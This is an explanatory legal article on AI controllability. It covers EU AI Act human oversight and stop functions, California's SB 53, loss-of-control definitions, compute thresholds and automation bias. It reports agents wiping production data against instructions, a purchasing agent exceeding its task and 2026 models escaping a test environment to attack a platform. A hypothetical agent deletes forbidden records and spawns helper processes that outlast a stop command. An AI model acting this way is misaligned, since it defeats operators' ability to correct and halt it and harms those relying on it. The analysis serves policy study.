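# Controllability as a Legal Requirement for AI: Oversight, Incident Reporting, Transparency and Enforcement

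## What it means in law for an AI system to be controllable

An AI system is controllable if people can reliably direct it, correct it, interrupt it or shut it down. Engineers have long controlled machines by comparing their output with the expected output and correcting the difference. Legislators took up controllability once AI systems began to carry out long tasks on their own, with access to files, payments and other software, and people could not always count on being able to stop them. The European Union and several US states and Asian countries now have laws that bear on it, and the AI agent incidents of summer 2026 strained those laws.

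Few of these laws use the word "controllability". Anyone looking for the duty has to assemble it from other terms, such as human oversight, loss of control, systemic risk and safety incident, and the terms change from one statute to the next. The main statutes are these:

- The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, meaning AI in listed uses such as hiring, and makes providers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic risk".
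- California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 makes large frontier developers, the companies that train the most compute-intensive models, publish a safety framework and report certain incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act places similar duties of publication and reporting on large developers.
- Illinois's Senate Bill 315 belongs to the same family and shares California's term for a reportable event, "critical safety incident".
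- China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 2023, oblige a provider that discovers unlawful content to stop generating and transmitting it.
- South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI and risk management for models trained with very large amounts of computation.
- Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks businesses to cooperate with government policy and sets no fines.

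### Controllability, oversight, safety and alignment

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a voluntary technical specification from two international standards bodies, sets two conditions for controllability. The system must show its state to a controller, for instance through logs or readings, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. Instructions enter at "control points", which may be physical switches or software functions. A system that can no longer receive or execute feasible instructions is in an "out of control state". The listed causes include a broken connection and a shortage of resources, so a system can be out of control without having aims of its own.

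The controller of an AI system may be a person or "another external agent", such as a separate monitoring program, so controllability does not require a human. Human oversight puts people in that role, and ISO/IEC call controllability a "technical prerequisite" of it. A robot mower with a working stop switch and nobody in the garden is controllable but not overseen. If the switch is broken, a guard can watch the mower but has no way to intervene.

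Safety and alignment are less closely related to controllability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. A program that can do very little may be safe even if nobody can switch it off. An aligned system tends to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A misaligned system is still controllable if people can reliably stop it, but it may conceal what it is doing or resist shutdown, which would make stopping it less reliable. Rules about control therefore often cover alignment as well.

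Control also has to belong to somebody. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that most writing on the subject discusses loss of control without first establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. For example, a company that uses an AI model can close its own account but cannot withdraw the model from anyone else. The model's provider can withdraw it but may not know what the company has connected it to. The AI Act accordingly distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or model and places it on the market, from the deployer, who uses a system under its own authority.

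Under the definition that Chin and colleagues propose, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a hospital might be able to switch off its triage software at any moment but not dare to, because it no longer has staff who could do the work without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of loss "passive loss of control" and leaves it out of its main discussion of the risk. Rules about stopping a system do not readily cover it either, since the hospital's software would pass any test of whether it stops.

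### What counts as losing control

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the definition of loss of control with the most legal weight in Europe. The chapter is part of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. It defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The test is whether commands work reliably, and the definition does not mention how much damage follows or how long the failure lasts.

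The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control scenarios as those in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". It expressly distinguishes these scenarios from present-day systems behaving in ways nobody intended. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which remains in the 2026 glossary. That phrase leaves open whether a scenario counts if control could be regained at extreme cost, while the newer definition includes such scenarios.

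Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, sort events into three bands by severity and persistence, that is, by how badly people suffer and how hard it is to interrupt the harm:

- Deviation is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
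- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Researchers who reviewed 130 works put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They took the figure from a 2011 US risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event at $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. They found 40 loss of control scenarios in the works, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these were classed as bounded loss of control and four as strict loss of control. The least damaging came to $30 billion, so the scenarios can't be used to determine where between $1.4 billion and $30 billion a deviation becomes something worse. The researchers also say that their boundaries are not exact.

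A more serious difficulty for legal use is that Stix and colleagues entered the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so the two axes of their graph cannot vary independently. The scheme therefore has no natural place for a model that nobody can shut down but that does little damage, even though a rule about stopping AI systems would be concerned with exactly that kind of model.

A hypothetical case illustrates why the choice matters. A medical-supplies wholesaler in Rotterdam assigns an AI agent to tidy its order database overnight and forbids it to delete anything. The agent runs on a general-purpose model from an outside provider. At two in the morning it starts deleting live orders. The engineer on call presses stop, which halts the main process but not four helper processes that the agent has started on other machines. These keep deleting orders for forty minutes, until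 she revokes the agent's passwords. Nobody is hurt, but restoring the records takes two days and costs €300,000.

If the same fault occurred in an agent that handles ordering for most of Europe's hospitals and ports, cutting off its access would mean closing the networks for three weeks, at a cost of several billion euros.

| Definition | The wholesaler | The Europe-wide version |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC: system cannot receive or execute instructions | Met for forty minutes | Met |
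| European Commission, Code of Practice: the bare definition | Met: the agent ignored an instruction and the stop failed | Met |
| European Commission, Code of Practice: definition read with the traits of systemic risk | Probably not met | Met |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Not met: recovery was quick and cheap | Probably met, though no figure marks "extremely costly" |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation only | Bounded loss of control |

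Which of the two readings of the Code applies matters in practice, because comparable events have already happened. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped a production database despite an instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought goods for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

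Stix and colleagues concede that the Code's wording could cover such events but argue that it should not. The Code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, which must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the value chain. One wholesaler's loss of orders meets none of these conditions. The recitals of the European Commission's text support this argument, since they provide that, in cases of doubt, the list of risks is to be read in light of the probability and severity of harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

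The narrow reading is probably right about the event, but it can still mislead a provider because the Code defines a risk. If the agent's stop command fails to reach helper processes in Rotterdam, it may fail for every other customer with the same set-up, and the provider has to assess that wider possibility. The €300,000 loss is then evidence about a much larger possible loss. Stix and colleagues allow for this when they describe some deviations as possible early warnings.

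A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 uses a much broader definition, under which an AI system is already in a loss of control scenario if it behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its operators intended. The wholesaler's agent did both. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, prefers the 2026 report's narrower wording because it confines emergency planning to catastrophes. He separates cases where recovery is extremely costly, for which governments need a plan to contain the system, from cases where recovery is impossible and only precautions taken beforehand can help. He also acknowledges that no definition is generally accepted. People disagree partly because they need the definition for different purposes. An official who may have to shut down a power grid wants a narrow definition, while a regulator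 collecting early warnings wants one broad enough to include incidents like the wholesaler's.

### Three forms of legal duty

A law can require that an AI system be controllable, that the risk of losing control be managed, or that information about control be disclosed. The wholesaler's overnight incident would be assessed differently under each approach.

A capability rule requires that the system can be stopped. A failed stop breaches the rule whether or not anyone suffers a loss, and an inspector can test for a breach by pressing the stop button. Evidence that the stop reached only one process out of five would be almost enough on its own to prove a breach. The AI Act's stop-function rule for high-risk systems takes this form, as does a much older rule from finance, discussed below.

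Under a duty to manage risk, a developer must look for ways in which people could lose control of its model, judge whether the risk is acceptable, and reduce it if it is not. The AI Act takes this approach to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory of the European Commission's Code must consider. The duty concerns conduct, so a developer can meet it and still have an accident, or breach it without one. This kind of duty suits AI because developers cannot promise that every attempt to stop a system will work. Its weakness is that developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, though the Code requires them to justify those criteria in their safety frameworks. In the Rotterdam case, a regulator would ask whether the provider had considered helper processes and what it did about them.

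Disclosure rules require a developer to say what it does to keep its system controllable, and sometimes to report when control fails. California's law relies heavily on disclosure, and Stix and colleagues note that it counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers must report. The obvious objection to relying on disclosure alone is that a company with weak controls may comply by describing them truthfully. The argument for disclosure is that regulators know little about which controls work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to assess how far current practices reduce risk.

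### The older rule: kill functionality in algorithmic trading

The capability form predates AI law. Trading firms have long let algorithms send orders to exchanges faster than any person could follow, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out how such firms must organise themselves. Under Article 12, headed "Kill functionality", a firm must be able in an emergency to "cancel immediately" any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. According to Better Regulation's legal database entry *Article 12 Kill functionality*, the current version has applied since 3 January 2018, more than six years before the AI Act entered into force.

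The third paragraph of the article requires a firm to be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent. According to a recital, withdrawal cannot be effective without this knowledge. Together, the paragraphs match fairly closely the two conditions in the ISO/IEC specification, that somebody can see what the system is doing and that somebody's instruction takes effect.

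Other articles require firms to keep the kill functionality usable. Compliance staff must at all times either have direct access to it or be in contact with the people who do. A firm's testing methods must ensure that it can switch off an algorithm when stressed markets make that necessary. Once a year, the firm must also test its controls, including the kill functionality, at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. A firm that buys its software from a vendor remains fully responsible under the European Commission's regulation, so it cannot excuse a failed stop by blaming the vendor.

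ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, told firms in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a single decision by the firm must be able to bring about the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset of them. This does not require a single button. A firm with several trading systems need not join them in one piece of software, and the functionality can combine switches with procedures. ESMA also warned that a button at the top of a unified system needs gradual procedures around it, since withdrawing every order at once can itself make the market disorderly.

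The precedent applies only partly to AI agents. Article 12 provides for cancelling orders that have not yet been executed, but completed trades stand. An unexecuted order is held at a known exchange, which has a standard way of cancelling it. When an agent deletes a record or sends an email, the action takes effect immediately, so a stop rule can prevent only the next action, and the speed of the stop matters much more. The identification requirement transfers better. The engineer in Rotterdam had a stop button, but for forty minutes she had no list of the processes it was supposed to stop.

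## Deciding which laws apply to a model or system

Whether the failed stop in Rotterdam broke a law depends on which laws applied to the agent, and the answer may differ for the wholesaler and the company that supplied the model. Both have to answer mostly the same questions: whether they are dealing with a model or a system, what it is for, how much computation was used to train it, how much its developer earns, where it is on sale or in use, and whether anyone outside the developer has access to it. The last question has become the most disputed because the agents that broke into outside companies' systems in summer 2026 did so during testing.

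### Model or system, and what it is for

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds components such as a user interface. The Act has no category for agents, but the European Commission says in its FAQ that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, so both sets of rules can apply. In Rotterdam, the model rules would apply to the outside provider, and the system rules would apply to whoever built the agent and to the wholesaler that used it.

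The rules for systems depend mostly on the system's purpose. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, among them biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, and AI that forms part of a product under those laws, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. An agent that tidies an order database appears on neither list, so the Act's stop-function rule would probably not apply to it. If the wholesaler used the same agent to rank job applicants, the agent would be high-risk. When the Commission drafted the Act, the estimate was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

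In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, narrowed the product category. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also moved machinery to a part of Annex I for which most of the Act does not apply directly. The control duties of a company that makes AI-controlled industrial robots therefore come mainly from the EU's machinery law.

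The larger change postponed the high-risk duties, including human oversight. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The European Union explains in the recitals that the technical standards that help companies show compliance were late, as were the national authorities and certification arrangements. As a result, the AI Act does not require anyone to build a stop function into a hiring system until December 2027.

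If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply only once its design changes significantly. For example, a company could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and not have to meet the oversight rules as long as it left the tool unaltered. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

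### Training compute and revenue

For models, the main test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat more than 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, or images or video from text. Some models that meet these criteria are not general-purpose, and some that don't meet them are. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the risk-management duties then apply to its provider. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret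 the Act authoritatively.

California's threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new model and must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must write and follow a safety framework, and the civil penalties apply only to them. The EU's systemic-risk test has no revenue condition, so a small company that trains a very large model has the full set of duties.

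A developer can estimate compute before training starts. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or fragment of a word in the training text). Roughly two of the six go to processing the token, and four go to working out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about

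6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and 36% of California's. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the EU threshold. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the main training run. The notice can therefore be due before the model exists.

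California's total also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If the developer in the example used a further 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.06 × 10^26 and California's law would apply.

A provider can contest the EU presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because the Commission's view is that the risks of a model with good safeguards still need managing. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold as posing systemic risk, and it says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

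Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or training on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100 billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^23 operations, one-fiftieth of that amount. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes institutions whose fine-tuning of open models quickly and materially changed the models' capabilities, using modest amounts of data and far less than a third of the compute. Fine-tuning on that scale could also make a model less likely to obey a stop command, and the company responsible would still be far below the threshold.

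The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Better training methods can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations, which a fixed threshold does not account for. Compute also does not measure what a running system can access, such as passwords, payment accounts or other machines. The Rotterdam stop button would have missed the four helper processes regardless of the model's size.

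The case for using compute is mostly practical, because a company can calculate it in advance, whereas capability tests need a model to test. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of Parliament, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. California's legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too.

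### Where the model is available, and in what form

*Article 2* of the European Union's AI Act sets the Act's scope. The Act applies to providers that place models or systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to deployers located in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if people in the EU use the output of their systems. It does not cover AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

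A customer can bring a foreign developer within the Act. Suppose a Canadian company supplies a model to a Brazilian firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Spain. The Commission then treats the model as being on the EU market and the Canadian company as its provider. If the Canadian company has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the Brazilian firm becomes the provider instead. Providers outside the EU must generally appoint an authorised representative in the EU. California's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where the company is based or where it sells.

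In EU law, placing a model on the market means supplying it on the EU market for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Offering access through an app or a programming interface counts, as does releasing the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) for public download.

Providers of open-weight models below the systemic-risk level need not write the usual technical documentation or appoint a representative. This exemption applies only if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, license the model so that anyone can use, modify and redistribute it, and do not charge for it. A provider loses the exemption if its licence bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

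None of this relief is available for a model with systemic risk, so the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would owe the full duties even if the model were free to download. A separate rule exempts free and open-source AI *systems* from the Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. California has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model. In both places, the developer of an open-weight model owes control duties even though it cannot recall or shut down copies on other people's machines.

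### Dates on which the duties apply

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | Providers (indicative threshold 10^23 operations; systemic risk presumed above 10^25) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce the model rules | Same providers | 2 August 2026 |
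| EU high-risk rules for listed uses (Annex III) | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| EU high-risk rules for products (Annex I) | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |
| California: reports on new models and critical safety incidents | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations) | 1 January 2026 |
| California: safety framework and internal-use assessments | Large frontier developers (also above $500 million in revenue) | 1 January 2026 |

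California's act doesn't specify a start date, so under the state's default rule it took effect on January 1 of the following year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 have their own definitions and start dates, so a developer that falls below California's thresholds still has to check both.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing

Article 2 contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models built specifically for scientific research and used for nothing else. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

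Other duties suggest the opposite. A provider of a model with systemic risk must manage that risk throughout the model's lifecycle. Under the Commission's guidelines, the lifecycle begins with the main pre-training run, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that signatories to the Code of Practice likewise commit to developing a model further only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

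The two sets of provisions fit together fairly well when a developer goes on to sell its model, because the developer knows that the Act will apply and has to manage the risk during training as well as afterwards. If nobody outside the company has ever used the model, the provisions fit together badly because it is unclear whether the lifecycle duties bind anyone yet.

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, explains how the Act could still apply to a developer's internal use. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so a company that gives its staff in Dublin an AI tool has arguably put that tool into service. Under one of the Act's recitals, when a provider builds its own general-purpose model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Article 2(8) would then exempt only work done before the company started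 using the system, internally or publicly.

On this reading, the scientific exemption would cover few internal systems, because science must be their only purpose. Another recital in the EU Act keeps any other AI system used for research within the Act's scope. The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. By that analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be science, while looking for a better way to train the next commercial model would be product research.

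Pistillo acknowledges the weaknesses of the analogy. The particle collider at CERN is enormous but plainly scientific, and a discovery made out of curiosity may end up in a product a year later. The memorandum leaves the question of internal use open. Its argument is also less useful for the events of 2026 than it may seem, because a model undergoing a security test has not yet entered service for its intended purpose. Even on Pistillo's reading, the test would probably be exempt, while an accident during the company's everyday use of the same model would not.

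The exclusion of real-world testing does not settle the matter either. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, a summary for healthcare managers, describes such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. A company plans a trial of that kind, whereas a model that breaks out of a closed test has real-world effects without anyone having planned to test it there.

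This gap became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission has since offered three different grounds for applying the Act to such cases:

- It told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic had done, might amount to placing a model on the market. It would decide case by case.
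- It told the reporter of Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties run from the start of pre-training until a model's retirement.
- An unnamed official later said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that it could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The remarks appeared in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays them.

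The first ground goes further than the Commission's own guidelines, under which internal use counts as market placement if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A regulator could argue that safety testing is essential to any AI product, but that would leave very little of the exemption for testing. The third ground is hard to reconcile with the definition of market placement, which requires somebody to supply the model in the course of a commercial activity. It does make intuitive sense, and Euronews reported that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. But Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent has entered service, and he maintains that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing.

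The lifecycle ground looks strongest, at least for some models. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model. If an escaped model shares its pre-training run with one already on sale in Europe, on this view it was also on the market during the test, and the duty to manage its risks applied. If it came from a new run and nobody outside the company had used it, Scannell's reading fits the text better. An investigator would therefore want to find out early which pre-training run the model came from.

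Others object to the consequences of a broad exemption. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves a controlled environment. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the difficulty more neutrally to Soares: the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market, and these models caused harm before that point.

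Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify how it interprets the research exemption before any amendment. He told MLex that if the exemption does cover models that break out of testing, the Act would need an update, because the risk arises when the technology becomes available and not when the public gets access to it. He also said that deciding case by case does not give companies enough legal certainty. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, believes the Commission already has the legal powers it needs, but he argues for clearer rules and fines large enough to discourage irresponsible conduct, without a ban on research. The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but left both research exemptions unchanged.

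The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and was still assessing their replies on 6 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month. If a decision is contested, the Court of Justice could eventually settle what the exemption means.

### Internal use under California's law

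California's law avoids much of this argument because a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins to train a large enough model, even if it never releases it. A large frontier developer's safety framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading the control of its developer or user.

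The framework must also cover how the company reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model "or use[s] it extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A test like the one that ended at Hugging Face would therefore fall within California's law if the model passed the compute threshold, but whether the company must report the escape depends on further conditions.

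The public learns less about internal models than the state does. A developer must publish a report only when it deploys a model, and giving outside specialists access to one mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. The quarterly summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The act also leaves "extensively" undefined, so the developer is the first to judge when its own use of a model is extensive enough to require a review.

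## Providing human oversight and a way to stop the system

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, is the closest EU law comes to a general requirement that people be able to stop an AI system. It binds providers of high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 for most listed uses, and Article 26 adds duties for deployers. Both would apply to the Rotterdam wholesaler's agent if it moved from tidying orders to scoring job applications and sending out invitations and rejections.

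### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of 27 July 2026) requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider may build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. An agent that rejects applicants by itself therefore needs stronger measures than a program that only suggests a shortlist.

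The fourth paragraph of the article requires that overseers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and detect unexpected behaviour. The engineer in Rotterdam could not see the four helper processes, so her agent would have had trouble meeting this requirement even if its stop button worked.

The people overseeing the system must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is an odd requirement for product law because it concerns the state of mind of someone the provider has never met. A provider could display a warning and argue that it had met its obligation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) analysed the provision and found that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a recruiter who has to review 300 applications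 by five o'clock will probably rely on the system's scores, however clear the warning is.

Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the agent gives an applicant 62 out of 100, a recruiter needs to know whether 62 is a probability, a rank among this week's applicants or a measure of similarity to past hires. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, or decide not to use the system in a given case. Reversing an output doesn't always undo its effects. A recruiter can turn a rejection into an invitation, but by then the applicant may have taken another job.

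Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, so the provider has to work out what it means for each system. For the recruitment agent, it might mean that no more rejections go out, half-read applications pass to a person, and a list shows which applicants have already had an answer. Cutting the power would also stop the agent, but the company might not know afterwards which applicants the agent had rejected.

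The Act's recitals explain its purpose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system has built-in limits it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. The system should also help the overseer decide whether, when and how to step in. Recitals are not binding, but Kaminski and Selbst point out in *An American’s Guide to the EU AI Act* that the EU's Court of Justice interprets laws in light of their stated purpose, so recitals affect what the articles mean.

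A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five, two reviewers working independently will both confirm one in 25, but if the second simply follows the first, the rate stays at one in five. The recital allows the system's logs to record the two checks automatically, but those records can't show whether the reviewers judged independently. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum work where they consider two checks disproportionate.

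### What the deployer must do

The deployer decides who is on duty to press the stop button that the provider supplies. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must use a high-risk system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July 2026 amendments left this wording unchanged.

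Authority is probably the easiest of these to get wrong. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's signature to pause the agent lacks that authority, and perhaps nobody has it overnight. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. It doesn't mention automation bias, although the deployer sets the workload and deadlines that encourage it.

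Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend its use. Suspending use is hard for an organisation that can no longer work without the system, like the hospital with its triage software.

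Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A job applicant who is rejected in January and complains in August may find that the employer has already deleted them, unless another law requires keeping them longer. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Banks and similar institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law.

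### What the draft standards add

Article 14 sets no numerical requirements for response times or for the share of errors an overseer should catch. Technical standards are supposed to supply such detail, which is why Kaminski and Selbst describe the Act as a "legal exoskeleton" of hard law around softer standards.

A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting prEN 18229-3, the relevant document for oversight. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft's table of contents divides oversight measures into review after the fact, intervention when an alert goes off, and continuous monitoring. It has separate headings for the time available to react, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output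 each have their own clause, as does moving to a safe state. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, whereas the Act mentions only awareness of it.

The draft may be less useful to deployers. BSI's British listing, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, says the draft is primarily intended for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. But the draft also covers measures that a provider leaves to its customers, including limits on the remaining risk.

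The first edition may not reflect all the criticism of the draft. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional measure to speed up the delayed AI standards. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they do so here, a flaw reported in September 2026 could remain in the published standard.

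The rest of the set is also at an early stage. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that EN 18286, a quality management standard that touches on human oversight, was approved in June. The companion draft on logging, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), went out for enquiry in May. In the meantime, companies can use national guidance, such as that from the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), though the December 2025 edition still refers to an earlier plan for a single standard on logging, transparency and oversight. An international draft, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), offers guidance on oversight and was open for comment until February 2026.

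### Whether overseers catch errors

These rules are based on the assumption that a person watching an AI system will notice when it goes wrong. The EU's data protection supervisor warns that deployers and the people affected may take this for granted and so rely on the system too much (EDPS, 2025). Experiments suggest the warning is justified.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the X-rays correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for the moderately experienced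 and 46% for the very experienced. The study was small, and its suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors might be even harder to catch, because radiologists would have less reason to be on guard.

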